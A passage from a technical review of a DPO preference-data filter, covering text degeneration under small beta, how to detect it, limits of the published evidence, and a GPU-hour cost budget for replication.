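Training on high-margin pairs with a small $\beta$ can make a model produce nonsense. Deng and colleagues took the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the highest external or implicit margins and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on them for two epochs at $\beta = 0.01$. Both models answered most questions normally. But Llama began a reply about a crossword puzzle with stray formatting markers, and Mistral's advice on dicing vegetables safely contained random symbols and dozens of words run together.

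DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become much less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. A small $\beta$ lets this continue for longer.

The usual training curves don't show that the text is deteriorating, because the loss is low and the margin is wide. The log-probability of the chosen responses is more informative, since it fell sharply in the Mistral run. Counting answers with repeated strings or stray markers detects the problem directly.

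Deng and colleagues avoided the collapse by lowering the learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ or stopping after the first epoch. In the first version of their paper, they still advise against a small $\beta$ because it might damage other abilities such as reasoning. But the same $\beta$ worked well on Llama-UltraFeedback, where one epoch on the filtered pairs gave the 45.17% mentioned above. A value of $\beta$ that suits one subset may therefore break training on another.

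### Gaps in the published evidence

Deng and colleagues ran each experiment only once and tested no model above 14B parameters, citing limited computing resources. They used judge models for every win rate and did no human evaluation. The filter's length-controlled lead had almost vanished at 14B, and it is an open question whether it returns, disappears or reverses in larger models.

Other groups have tested related filters, but neither the LossDiff-IRM researchers nor Qi and colleagues compared theirs with BeeS, so their results are not a replication of it.

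Deng and colleagues have published their code, so replicating their work mostly requires compute. A replication could follow the good example of Oh and colleagues, who report means and variances over several random seeds and release their configuration files and judge prompts along with their code.

### A cost budget

The following GPU time budget is for one 8B policy and all 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. It is based on Deng and colleagues' timings on four A100 GPUs, where full training took nine hours and scoring 100,000 responses took two. It assumes that GPU time is proportional to the number of pairs and parameters, and excludes answer generation and judging.

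| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Train on all pairs | 36.0 |
| Score all responses with the 8B external model | 9.8 |
| Train the 3B implicit scorer on 2,000 pairs | 0.4 |
| Compute the implicit margins | 7.3 |
| Train on the best 10% | 3.6 |

Scoring and filtered training together take 21.1 GPU-hours, about 40% less than the 36 GPU-hours for full training. Scoring takes 17.5 GPU-hours however many pairs survive, so a single run saves compute only if the filter keeps less than about half of them. Later runs that reuse the scores take 3.6 GPU-hours.

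Testing the filter also uses compute. One full-data run takes 36 GPU-hours, and the random subset, the matched-steps run, the two single-signal runs and a 10% sample of the dropped pairs take another 18. With these controls included, the filter starts to save compute overall at the third training run on the dataset. Repeating every run with three seeds delays that to the sixth run, or to the fourth if the full-data control is run only once.
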